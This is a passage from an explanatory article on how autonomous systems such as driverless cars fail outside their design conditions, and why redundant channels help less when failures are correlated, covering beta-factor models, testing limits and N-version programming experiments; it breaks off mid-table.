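# Brittleness of autonomous systems and the limits of redundancy

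## What are brittleness and redundancy?

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task with little or no human control, such as a driverless car, a delivery drone, or an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines. Such a system is brittle if it works well in the conditions its designers planned for but its performance drops sharply outside them. Engineers usually guard against failure with redundancy, which means giving a system more than one way to perform a function in case one fails. Airliners have carried several flight computers for decades, and most driverless cars carry several kinds of sensor. Redundancy has long protected machines against broken parts, but its value against brittleness is less certain.

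### The parts of an autonomous system

A driverless car works in a sequence of stages, starting with its sensors. A camera records light, a lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and a radar does much the same with radio waves and also measures speed. Perception software, today mostly neural networks, turns these readings into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian 30 metres ahead who is walking to the left. Planning software then picks a path and a speed, and control software converts the plan into commands for the steering and brakes. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle with the same sequence, but with sonar in place of the camera.

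Each stage uses the output of the previous stage without checking it. If perception omits a pedestrian from its list of objects, the planner may choose a path through the spot where the pedestrian is standing, even though the planner has not malfunctioned.

Simpler automation has the same parts as an autonomous system but handles a narrower range of conditions and functions. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report by the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, limits traditional automation to the specific actions its designers gave it and reserves "autonomy" for more complex software that handles a broader range. The maker of a driverless car specifies this range as the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds and times of day in which the car is meant to drive itself. At Level 4 on the industry's scale of 0 to 5, the car needs no human backup inside the domain and does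 not drive itself outside it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a system for freeways in daytime and good weather, which might use satellite positioning to check that the car is on a freeway and computer vision to check for fog. The vision software makes mistakes, so the car can wrongly classify conditions as inside or outside its domain.

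The written domain is only a rough guide to what the car can handle. A neural network learns from examples, and its training data may include few from some parts of the domain. New things also appear inside the domain, such as a type of vehicle that did not exist when the engineers collected their data. Engineers call an input unlike the training data out-of-distribution, and a car can encounter such an input on a sunny motorway while operating within its stated limits. "The conditions a system was built for" can mean either the written domain or the smaller, irregular region that its design and data cover. Brittle failures happen at the edge of this smaller region, and nobody has mapped that edge.

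### Brittleness and its neighbours

Most people in the field start from a definition by David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) describes brittleness as a rapid fall-off or collapse in performance when events push a system beyond the disturbance and variation it can handle. The word comes from materials science. Under a growing load, glass shows no visible change until it shatters, whereas copper bends.

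A brittle system's performance stays steady at first as conditions move away from those it was designed for, and then drops.

On a curve of performance against disturbance, reliability is the height of the flat part. An unreliable system fails often even under the conditions its designers planned for. Robustness is the length of the flat part, or how much outside disturbance the system can absorb before performance suffers. Brittleness is the steepness of the drop that follows. A system with a short flat part and a gentle drop lacks robustness but is not brittle, while a system with a very long flat part is still brittle if its performance then drops steeply.

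People use "resilience" to mean several of these things. Woods (2015) sorted the uses into four groups, among them rebound after a shock, a synonym for robustness, and the opposite of brittleness. Woods prefers the last and calls it "graceful extensibility", the ability to stretch when surprised. The everyday meaning, recovery after a disturbance, is more useful for telling the terms apart. For example, a drone that drops out of the sky in a gust is brittle, but it is also resilient in the everyday sense if it is flying again two minutes later.

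Two imaginary machines show that reliability and brittleness can vary independently. The first is a lane-keeping system that steers by painted lines and loses them once in 100,000 kilometres of well-marked motorway. It is reliable but brittle, because a light snowfall that hides the lines makes it useless within a few hundred metres. The second is a cheap robot vacuum cleaner that drives until it bumps into something, turns at random and drives on. It is unreliable, because it gets stuck under a sofa every week, but it is hardly brittle, because it gets stuck about as often in a strange house, in the dark or after the owner has moved all the furniture.

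A good record under normal conditions therefore gives little information about how performance will drop outside them. Woods goes further, arguing that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, partly because staff anticipate problems and quietly compensate for them. The evidence comes mostly from case studies of organisations such as hospitals, where an emergency department can call in more staff when patient numbers surge. Whether it applies to machines is a matter of judgement. If it does, driverless cars are at a disadvantage because they have no driver to adapt when problems arise.

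### Faults, errors and failures

Redundancy developed around a particular account of how systems fail. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard version. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

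Suppose a burst of radiation strikes a memory chip in the car and flips one digit in a stored lidar distance. The burst is the fault, and the wrong distance is the error. If the next scan overwrites the number before any software reads it, the error has no effect. If the planner reads it first and brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist, the car has failed. Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2019) point out in *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* that only some faults become errors and only some errors become failures. Engineers can add protection at each step.

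At every scale, the failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it. Faults can also lie dormant. A programming mistake may have no effect for years until an unusual combination of inputs activates it.

Avižienis and colleagues also judge failure by what the system is for, not only by its written specification. A car that hits someone while doing exactly what its specification requires has still failed, and the fault is in the specification.

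### Forms of redundancy

Engineers call each redundant means of doing a job a channel. A channel may be a sensor with its software, or one of several computers. In the simplest arrangement, the channels work in parallel and any one of them can do the job alone, as with the two hydraulic circuits in an ordinary car's brakes.

In a standby arrangement, the second channel is held in reserve until the first fails. Plinke and Braasch, two reliability engineers, describe driverless cars in which a fault-tolerant subsystem takes over when the main one fails, possibly with reduced performance. The spare only helps if the system detects the failure and signals the spare to start. Fault coverage is the probability that the system detects a failed channel and switches it out correctly.

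When two computers disagree, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Majority voting uses three computers and a component called the voter, which compares their outputs and passes on the one that two of them share. Engineers call such schemes "M out of N", so a two-out-of-three system needs two working channels. *Computer-aided design of fault-tolerant hardware architectures for autonomous driving systems* (2023) applies the notation to the sensors and controllers of driverless cars. Voting also hides the failures it corrects. A three-computer system that has lost one computer behaves just as before, and the next failure can be fatal unless the system reports the first.

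Identical channels protect against physical damage, assuming that hardware components fail independently. They don't protect against a lasting mistake in the program, because every copy contains it. Avižienis and colleagues prescribe diversity for such mistakes, meaning separate designs and implementations of the same function. A car with camera, lidar and radar has physical diversity, since the three sensors measure different things.

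The oldest backup for an automated system is a person. Schorn (2021), in a thesis on automated driving, requires that after a single failure certain systems keep running long enough either to hand over to a human driver or to bring the car to a safe state themselves. A human driver is about as different from the automated system as a backup can be, but is not always ready to take over. The U.S. Air Force's review draws on about four decades of research in which people supervising automation lost track of the situation and so performed worse when they had to step in.

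A lift is fail-safe because it can stop when something breaks. It can break down every week without hurting anyone, so Jenihhin and colleagues treat reliability and safety as separate properties. A driverless car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot simply stop. It has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps steering and braking after a fault. In *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues base that ability at Level 4 on redundancy.

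### The arithmetic of independent channels

Suppose a car's camera and radar channels each miss one obstacle in 1,000, so each has a miss probability of *p* = 0.001. If the misses are independent, the chance that both channels miss the same obstacle is *p* × *p*, or one in a million. Adding the second sensor would then cut the number of obstacles the car misses by a factor of 1,000.

With two-out-of-three voting, the system fails when at least two channels fail. Exactly two channels can fail in three ways, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and all three can fail in one way, with probability *p*³. The total is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about three in a million for *p* = 0.001. This is higher than the two-sensor figure, and the design requires a third channel.

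Designers pay for a third sensor and majority voting to reduce false alarms. If the car brakes whenever either of two sensors reports an obstacle, it also brakes for every phantom that either reports. Two sensors that each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 occasions together raise about two in 1,000. Requiring two of three sensors to agree reduces both missed obstacles and false alarms to about three in a million.

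These calculations are also attractive because they reduce the testing needed. Supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and supporting a claim of one in a million takes about three million. If two components are assumed to fail independently, two campaigns of about 3,000 trials each can replace one of three million. For whole vehicles, Jenihhin and colleagues cite calculations that put the road testing needed at billions of miles.

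The gain depends heavily on how good the channels are to begin with:

| Each channel fails with probability | Both of two channels fail | At least two of three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Voting cuts failures more than 300-fold in the top row of the table but makes no difference in the bottom row, and it increases failures when channels are even less reliable than that. A brittle channel moves down the table suddenly, for example in fog or snow. So even if channels fail completely independently, redundancy helps least when the system is furthest outside the conditions its designers planned for.

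### Safety ratings that add up

Safety standards apply similar reasoning. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions from safety integrity level 1 to level 4. At level 1, a function that is needed only rarely must fail in fewer than one in 10 of the demands made on it. Each higher level tightens that limit by a factor of ten, reaching one in 10,000 at level 4. The car industry's ISO 26262, which derives from IEC 61508, uses the letters A to D, with D the strictest. The manufacturer sets the letter according to how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could avert the harm. A driverless car has no driver to avert the harm, which pushes its ratings up.

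ISO 26262 lets a maker split a requirement between two parts, a step called decomposition. A level D requirement may become two level B requirements, or one C and one A. If A counts as 1 and D as 4, each pair adds up to the original, much as exponents add when you multiply probabilities. For emergency braking, a maker could develop a camera channel and a radar channel to level B each, which is usually much cheaper than developing one channel to level D.

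Decomposition only loosely resembles multiplying probabilities. It relaxes the rigour of development, meaning the reviews and tests that guard against design mistakes, but the limit on random hardware failures still applies to the whole function at its original level. The equivalence between two B-grade developments and one D-grade development is a rule of the standard, not the result of a calculation. Under the standard, the maker must also show that the two parts are independent enough that no single cause disables both and the failure of one does not bring down the other.

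### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The first assumption here is that the channels fail independently. Avižienis and colleagues state that fault tolerance relies on this independence, and they list common-mode failures that designers had assumed to be independent among the ways redundancy falls short. A single power supply that feeds both computers can cause such a failure, as can a low sun that blinds two cameras. Engineers call the failure of several channels from one shared cause a common-cause failure, and squaring *p* does not account for it.

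The arithmetic also covers only dangers that come from parts breaking. Suppose a police officer at a junction is waving traffic to a halt while the light is green. The camera, lidar and radar all detect a person, and the software classifies the person correctly, but the planner applies its rule for green lights and the car drives on. This is a functional insufficiency, a hazard that arises when every part works as designed but the design does not fit the situation. The car industry covers such hazards in a separate standard, ISO 21448, under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

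Brittleness is harder to rule out in learned components. The National Academies observe that data specify what such a component should do, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Three copies of the planner at that junction would all decide to drive on. A planner from another company might do better if its engineers had accounted for police officers.

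## How much does redundancy gain when failures are correlated?

In real machines, redundant channels often fail together. O'Connor, in *The Danger of Common Cause Failure*, describes an Eastern Air Lines flight from Miami to the Bahamas on which all three engines failed because missing O-ring seals let their oil leak out. If each engine failed independently on one flight in 10,000, all three would fail on about one flight in a trillion.

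### Failures with a shared cause

Some shared causes strike every channel at once, as when lightning destroys two computers in one cabinet. A spare on a shelf would survive and could take over. A design defect, however, makes identical units fail in the same way, perhaps months apart, and the spare has the same defect. Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, calls the lightning strike a common event failure and the design defect a common mode failure. *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability* (Jones, 2012) counts both as common-cause failures. Jones (2016) expects such failures on a flight to Mars, based on the history of life-support equipment on the International Space Station. The crew there would probably need a changed design instead of another spare.

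Channels can also fail together because the failure of one causes the other to fail. *Redundancy Killers* (Yellman, 1998) distinguishes these cascades from failures with a common external cause.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest model of common-cause failure dates from 1975 and adds one parameter, β. Each channel still fails with probability *p*, but a fraction β of those failures comes from causes that affect all the channels at once, and the rest from causes that affect each channel separately. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* presents this as an approximation and gives vibration, contamination and poor maintenance as typical shared causes.

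Two channels can then fail together in two ways. A shared cause strikes with probability β*p*, or both channels happen to fail separately, with probability (1 − β)²*p*². The total is roughly

β*p* + (1 − β)²*p*².

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is about 0.0000008. The two channels fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times the one-in-a-million rate for independent failures. Shared causes account for 99% of these joint failures, although they cause only a tenth of each channel's failures.

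Adding a third channel barely lowers the total, from 100.8 in a million to 100.0, because it shrinks the second term to less than one in a billion but leaves the first unchanged. Two-out-of-three voting gives about 102 in a million, slightly worse than two channels in parallel.

Shared causes set a minimum failure probability that extra channels cannot lower. For independent units, Jones (2021), in *Redundancy*, calculates the number needed as the logarithm of the target failure probability divided by the logarithm of *p*. With *p* = 0.001, three units are enough to reach a target of one in a billion. With β = 0.1, no number of units reaches that target, because the minimum is one in 10,000. Redundancy can therefore reduce the failure probability by at most a factor of 1/β, which here is ten. Halving *p* cuts the joint failures of two independent channels to a quarter, but when shared causes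 dominate, halving either *p* or β only halves joint failures.

Jones (2025) reports in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that common causes typically account for one tenth of all failures. He concludes that when common causes are significant and the units are already fairly reliable, adding identical units beyond the second or third usually helps little. He recommends working on the shared causes instead, by buying from different manufacturers, using different technologies, shielding the units from one another, and giving them separate power supplies, controllers and locations.

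The beta-factor model underestimates the benefit of a third or fourth channel because it assumes that every shared cause disables all the channels. In practice, a shared cause may disable only two pumps out of four. The alpha-factor model allows for this by using a separate fraction of failure events for each number of units that fail together. Harden (2017), in *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?*, applied this model to the data lines of a spacecraft. The failure probability of a single line, 0.001, was illustrative, and the fractions came from nuclear power plants because the space industry had too little data of its own. The table compares Harden's results with the two simpler calculations.

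| Identical channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.1 | All fail, in Harden's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 14,300 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 24,300 |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 39,700 |
| 8 | 1 in a trillion trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 233,000 |

Harden advises against using more than four lines because each further line removes less than 1% of the failures that a single line would have. That percentage is small partly because the first four lines already remove 97.5% of those failures. Going from four lines to eight removes more than four-fifths of the rest. Still, the second line alone cuts failures 14-fold, and cutting them by about the same factor again takes six more lines.

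The right value of β depends on the equipment and the cause of failure. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors, and More* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of failures at American nuclear plants. In one category of motor-driven pump failures, about 1% of failure events disable both pumps in a pair. When the cause is environmental, such as debris or abnormal temperature, the share rises to about 3.5%. The plants recorded about 33 common-cause events a year in 1997–2001 but only about three a year in 2017–2020, which leaves analysts with less data for estimating these fractions.

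Software has no comparable record. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the laboratory that keeps the database to explore whether operating experience could provide such figures for digital control systems, but the work was unfinished when Ma and colleagues wrote. A carmaker therefore has much weaker grounds for assuming β = 0.1 for two perception channels than an engineer has for two pumps.

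In the worked example, the redundant pair fails a tenth as often as one channel. That gain is well worth having, but a designer who assumed independence would have claimed a factor of 1,000. Shared causes dominate the pair's remaining failures because the second channel has removed nearly all the others. The example therefore doesn't support the argument that redundancy "backfires" because common causes dominate the remaining failures and so defeat its purpose. In *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009) describe several influential articles that made this argument.

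### From shared causes to correlation

The beta-factor model works well for pumps because engineers can inspect their failures and sort them by cause. It is harder to apply to two neural networks that both fail to detect a cyclist, because engineers may be unable to tell whether both failed for the same reason. Failure correlation measures how much more often two channels fail together than they would if they failed independently, so it can be calculated without knowing the causes.

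Write 1 when a channel fails and 0 when it works. For two channels that each fail with probability *p*, the covariance of these scores is the probability that both fail minus *p*², the value expected under independence. Each score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the variance:

ρ = (P(both fail) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*) ≈ ρ*p* + *p*²,

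where the last step uses the fact that 1 − *p* is almost 1 when failures are rare. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, use this formula for the perception software of driverless cars.

Dividing the formula by *p* gives the probability that one channel fails once the other has failed, which is about ρ + *p*. With *p* = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, a backup that normally fails on one in 1,000 occasions fails on about one in ten of the occasions when the car needs it. For small *p*, ρ has almost the same effect as β.

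In this formula, *p*² is the joint failure rate for independent channels, and ρ*p* is the excess due to correlation. The joint rate stays close to *p*² only if ρ is much smaller than *p*. When ρ = *p*, the two terms are equal, and the channels fail together twice as often as independent channels would. When ρ is much larger than *p*, the excess makes up most of the joint failure rate. The next table shows how many times less often two channels fail together than a single channel fails.

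| Correlation ρ | Gain if *p* = 0.1 | Gain if *p* = 0.001 | Gain if *p* = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 500 | 990 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |

A correlation of 0.01, which most statistical work treats as negligible, makes little difference for poor channels, as the column for *p* = 0.1 shows. But for channels that fail once in 100,000 occasions, it reduces the gain from redundancy to a thousandth of what it would be if failures were independent. Carmakers need very good channels, so the problem is worst for them.

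A correlation of this size can arise even when neither channel affects the other and no part is broken. Suppose that a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 10,000 in clear weather and 9% of obstacles in fog, that 1% of obstacles appear in fog, and that the sensors' misses are independent within each kind of weather. Overall, each sensor misses about one obstacle in 1,000, so multiplying the two rates predicts that both will miss about one in a million. Both actually miss about 81 in a million, nearly all of them in fog. The correlation is about 0.08, entirely because fog is hard for both sensors. Failures of channels that are brittle in the same conditions will therefore be correlated, even if the designer has carefully separated their wiring and power supplies.

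### What testing can prove

A developer could try to settle the matter by testing the complete system and counting failures. Suppose the system fails with probability *p* on each trial. The chance that it completes *N* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which for small *p* is very close to e⁻ᵖᴺ. If that chance is below some small number α, and the system has nevertheless come through all *N* trials, the tester can reject the idea that it fails with probability *p* or more. Setting e⁻ᵖᴺ equal to α and solving for *N* gives the number of failure-free trials needed:

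*N* = −ln(α)/*p*.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so supporting a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. For 99.99% confidence, −ln(α) is about 9.2, and the same claim takes about 9,200 trials. A single failure during the tests raises the 95% requirement from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, where *p* is the claimed failure rate.

The formula gives impractically long test times when *p* is very small. Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, worked out the consequences for aircraft and other life-critical systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They give the usual requirement for such systems as a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. A system that just meets the one-in-a-billion target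 on ten-hour missions runs for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, between failures. Testing ten copies at once would cut the expected wait for one failure to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies would still take 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also looked for shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate dropped from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running. Another shortcut is faster testing, which helps with systems that receive an input once a day. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more a second, and its makers tend to use all the computing power available, which leaves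 little room to speed up testing.

Butler and Finelli also reject redundancy as a shortcut to showing that a system has a very low failure rate. The shortcut is to test two separately written programs to a modest level and multiply their failure probabilities, which is valid only if the programs fail independently. They argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it as an axiom.

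Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar view about software. They wrote that the dependability required of the most critical software is often near or beyond the state of the art, and that it is more often difficult to demonstrate than to achieve. In a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the reliability that engineers can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, writes that analyses that put the chance of an accident as low as regulators require are still "so often wrong", even after intensive and expensive work.

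The same arithmetic was applied to driverless cars in 2016. To show with 95% confidence that its cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That distance is 3 divided by the death rate, and *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover it. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's study for the RAND Corporation, found that other claims can require hundreds of billions of miles. It concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a car goes on sale. Miles that customers drive later also provide evidence, but they expose the public to the risk.

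### The test data for a redundant car

Gottschalk and colleagues asked how much redundancy reduces the testing needed if the channels' errors are correlated. They measured testing by the number of labelled frames, camera images in which a person has marked what the software should detect.

Gottschalk and colleagues began with the German roads of 2019, where one person died for every 250 million kilometres driven. In the most favourable case, one frame for every ten metres is enough, which makes 25 billion frames per death. Achieving statistical confidence multiplies this by 3, requiring automated cars to be ten times safer than people multiplies it by 10, and reserving half of the permitted risk for causes other than perception doubles it. The result is 1.5 trillion frames. At five minutes a frame and the German minimum wage, labelling them would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of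 Germany's GDP that year. In the least favourable case, the result is 23,000 trillion frames.

The three researchers describe several of these factors as ad hoc, and a reader could reasonably change them. Counting injuries instead of deaths would cut the total roughly a hundredfold. Skipping frames in which nothing dangerous is happening would also reduce the total. They reject that option because fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems have begun in situations that looked harmless to people, and nobody has shown how to separate the dangerous frames from the rest.

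Two independent channels would make the testing manageable. The favourable case allows one fatal perception error in five billion kilometres. If either channel alone can detect the hazard, and their errors are independent, each channel may err once in about 71,000 kilometres, the square root of five billion. Each then needs about 261,000 kilometres of failure-free testing. This is slightly more than three times 71,000 because two tests give two chances of a wrong conclusion, so each must be a little stricter. The two tests total 522,000 kilometres, or 52.2 million frames, and labelling them at the same rate would cost about 40 million euros.

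The saving is a factor of nearly 29,000, although the exact figure depends on what counts as one trial. Gottschalk and colleagues treat each kilometre as a trial, so two errors anywhere in the same kilometre count as a joint failure. If each ten-metre frame were a trial instead, the same method would require only about 5 million frames.

With a correlation of 0.01, the *p*² term becomes negligible beside ρ*p*, so the pair fails about a hundredth as often as one channel. To meet the same target for the whole system, each channel may err only once in 50 million kilometres, compared with once in 71,000 if the channels were independent. Testing both to that standard takes 36.9 billion frames, which is about a fortieth of the data needed to test the whole system directly but 700 times as much as independent channels would need. Adding a third channel that also has a correlation of 0.01 with the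 first two reduces the figure only to about 5 billion frames, whereas three independent channels would need 1.5 million. Gottschalk and colleagues remark that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature, and those they measured between simple image classifiers were at least ten times higher.

Before relying on the smaller test, the developer would also have to show that the correlation, ρ, is low enough. The full saving requires ρ to be no larger than about *p*, the failure rate of one channel. An estimate of a correlation from *N* trials has a typical error of about 1/√*N*. To show that ρ is below *p*, the developer must get this error below *p*, which takes about *z*²/*p*² trials, where *z* depends on the confidence required. The whole system's permitted failure rate is *p*², so the number of trials is *z*² divided by that rate. Gottschalk and colleagues put *z*² at about 2.7 for 95%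 confidence, compared with a factor of 3 for testing the whole system directly, so the two tests need about the same number of trials.

Counting failures gives the same answer without any theory of correlations. Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 occasions, and the developer wants to show that the second fails in no more than one in 100 of the cases where the first has failed. The formula for failure-free trials requires about 300 failures of the first channel, with the second working every time. Collecting them takes about 300,000 occasions. Testing the pair directly for the equivalent claim, no more than one joint failure in 100,000 occasions, also takes about 300,000. Testing the channels separately saves data only if the developer assumes something about how they fail together, and that assumption cannot come from the test results.

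Gottschalk and colleagues don't object to indirect safety arguments if engineers state the assumptions and check them carefully. An engineer can argue for a low correlation from knowledge of how the channels work, such as the fact that radar does not depend on daylight. But the argument has to hold in the conditions where the car will drive, which vary from place to place and year to year. Even 300,000 clean trials in California would be weak evidence about whether the same two channels fail together in a Norwegian winter.

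## Do separately built programs and neural networks fail independently?

Extra copies of a program share its mistakes, so redundancy in software needs programs that differ. In the late 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The versions then run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method rests on the conjecture that teams working separately will rarely make the same mistake.

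Supporters expected savings as well as reliability. They argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and that developers could test two versions cheaply by running both on many inputs and accepting matching outputs as correct. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs already controlled the flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg.

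### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, doubted the conjecture because they suspected that people solving a hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places, even when they work alone. Their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a direct test.

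Nine students in Virginia and eighteen in Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads a set of radar reflections, checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any book but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the shared faults Knight and Leveson were looking for.

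They ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If one occurred every ten minutes, a million would correspond to about 20 years of use.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. The actual number was 1,255. Under independence, we would expect three or more programs to fail together less than once in the million tests, but this happened 704 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

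Knight and Leveson calculated that the total number of shared failures was about 100 standard deviations above the number expected under independence, and they rejected independence. Programs written at different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would have been expected to share about 0.3 failures.

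The programs contained 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. In one case, students had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees, or if it is zero because the line doubles back. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Because the rest of their code differed, the mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry rather than the specification, which they had already corrected with the help of an earlier experiment.

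### The dispute

Avižienis and three of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise instead of proper N-version programming. They objected to the short specification, the limited testing and the small scale. They pointed to their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. They had found 82 faults before acceptance testing, and only one pair was identical.

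About five years after their first results, Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because a voter fails when most versions are wrong on the same input, and different faults can cause that. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so much of the design that the versions had little room to differ. Some of that detail was there because every version had to compute the same intermediate results for the voter to compare, so more frequent voting leaves less room for diversity.

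A replication is stronger evidence than either side's arguments. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, had 20 programs written at four universities with methods close to those used at UCLA. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports that, after 921,000 simulated inputs, the group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

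The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines are a poor stand-in for professional teams. The original experiment's only evidence on this point is an anecdote about a participant with more than ten years' professional experience who made errors that coincided with those of a student who had none. Knight and Leveson concluded that independence did not hold for their problem, and that nobody should rely on it when calculating the reliability of a critical system. They did not conclude, as people often claim, that N-version programming fails to improve reliability.

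### Why hard inputs cause shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. They considered all the programs that competent teams might write from one specification. For a given input *x*, θ(*x*) is the fraction of those programs that fail, so θ measures how hard the input is. The average of θ over all inputs is *p*, the failure probability of a randomly chosen program.

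Two teams that never communicate amount to two separate draws from this population. On input *x*, both versions fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, that is E[θ²]. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − *p*², so

P(both fail) = *p*² + Var(θ).

A variance cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally hard. So if some inputs are harder than others, two versions will on average fail together more often than independence predicts. This happens even if the teams have no contact, just as fog alone could make the camera and lidar in the earlier example fail together. The formula describes an average over pairs, so a particular pair can still fail together less often.

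Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version fails on a hard input with probability θ = 0.1, and that no version fails on the rest. Then *p* is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million that independence would give. If one version fails, the input must be hard, so the other version fails with probability 0.1.

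That is almost the same result as the beta-factor model gave for β = 0.1, but here a third version helps. It works on 90% of the inputs on which the first two both fail, so all three fail together on only one input in 100,000.

The benefit depends on how hard the hard inputs are. In each row of this table, a single version fails once in 1,000 inputs.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a version fails on a hard input | Both of two versions fail | At least two of three fail |
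|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00028 |
| 0.2% | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 0.125% | 0.8 | 0.0008 | 0.0011 |

Voting gives no benefit in the third row and is slightly harmful in the last, because the majority is usually wrong on hard inputs. Testing that measures only each version's overall failure rate cannot distinguish these rows.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that teams build by deliberately different methods, such as different algorithms. Each method then has its own hard inputs. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties of an input under methods A and B, the probability that a version of each kind fails is

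P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two versions built by different methods can fail together less often than they would if they failed independently. Suppose each method has trouble with 1% of inputs, as in the example. If no input is hard for both methods, the two versions never fail together. If half of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, they fail together once in 20,000 inputs, half as often as two versions built by the same method. So a designer should look for methods with different weaknesses, and not rely only on keeping the teams apart.

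### Neural networks trained separately

Gottschalk and colleagues, who had calculated how much test data a redundant car would need, tested whether training neural networks on different examples could substitute for having different teams write programs. They trained small image classifiers in pairs, some to recognise handwritten letters and others to sort small colour photographs of animals and machines into ten classes. They varied whether the two networks in a pair shared training images, a design, and a method for setting their initial weights.

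| Training images | Correlation, letters | Accuracy, letters | Correlation, photographs | Accuracy, photographs |
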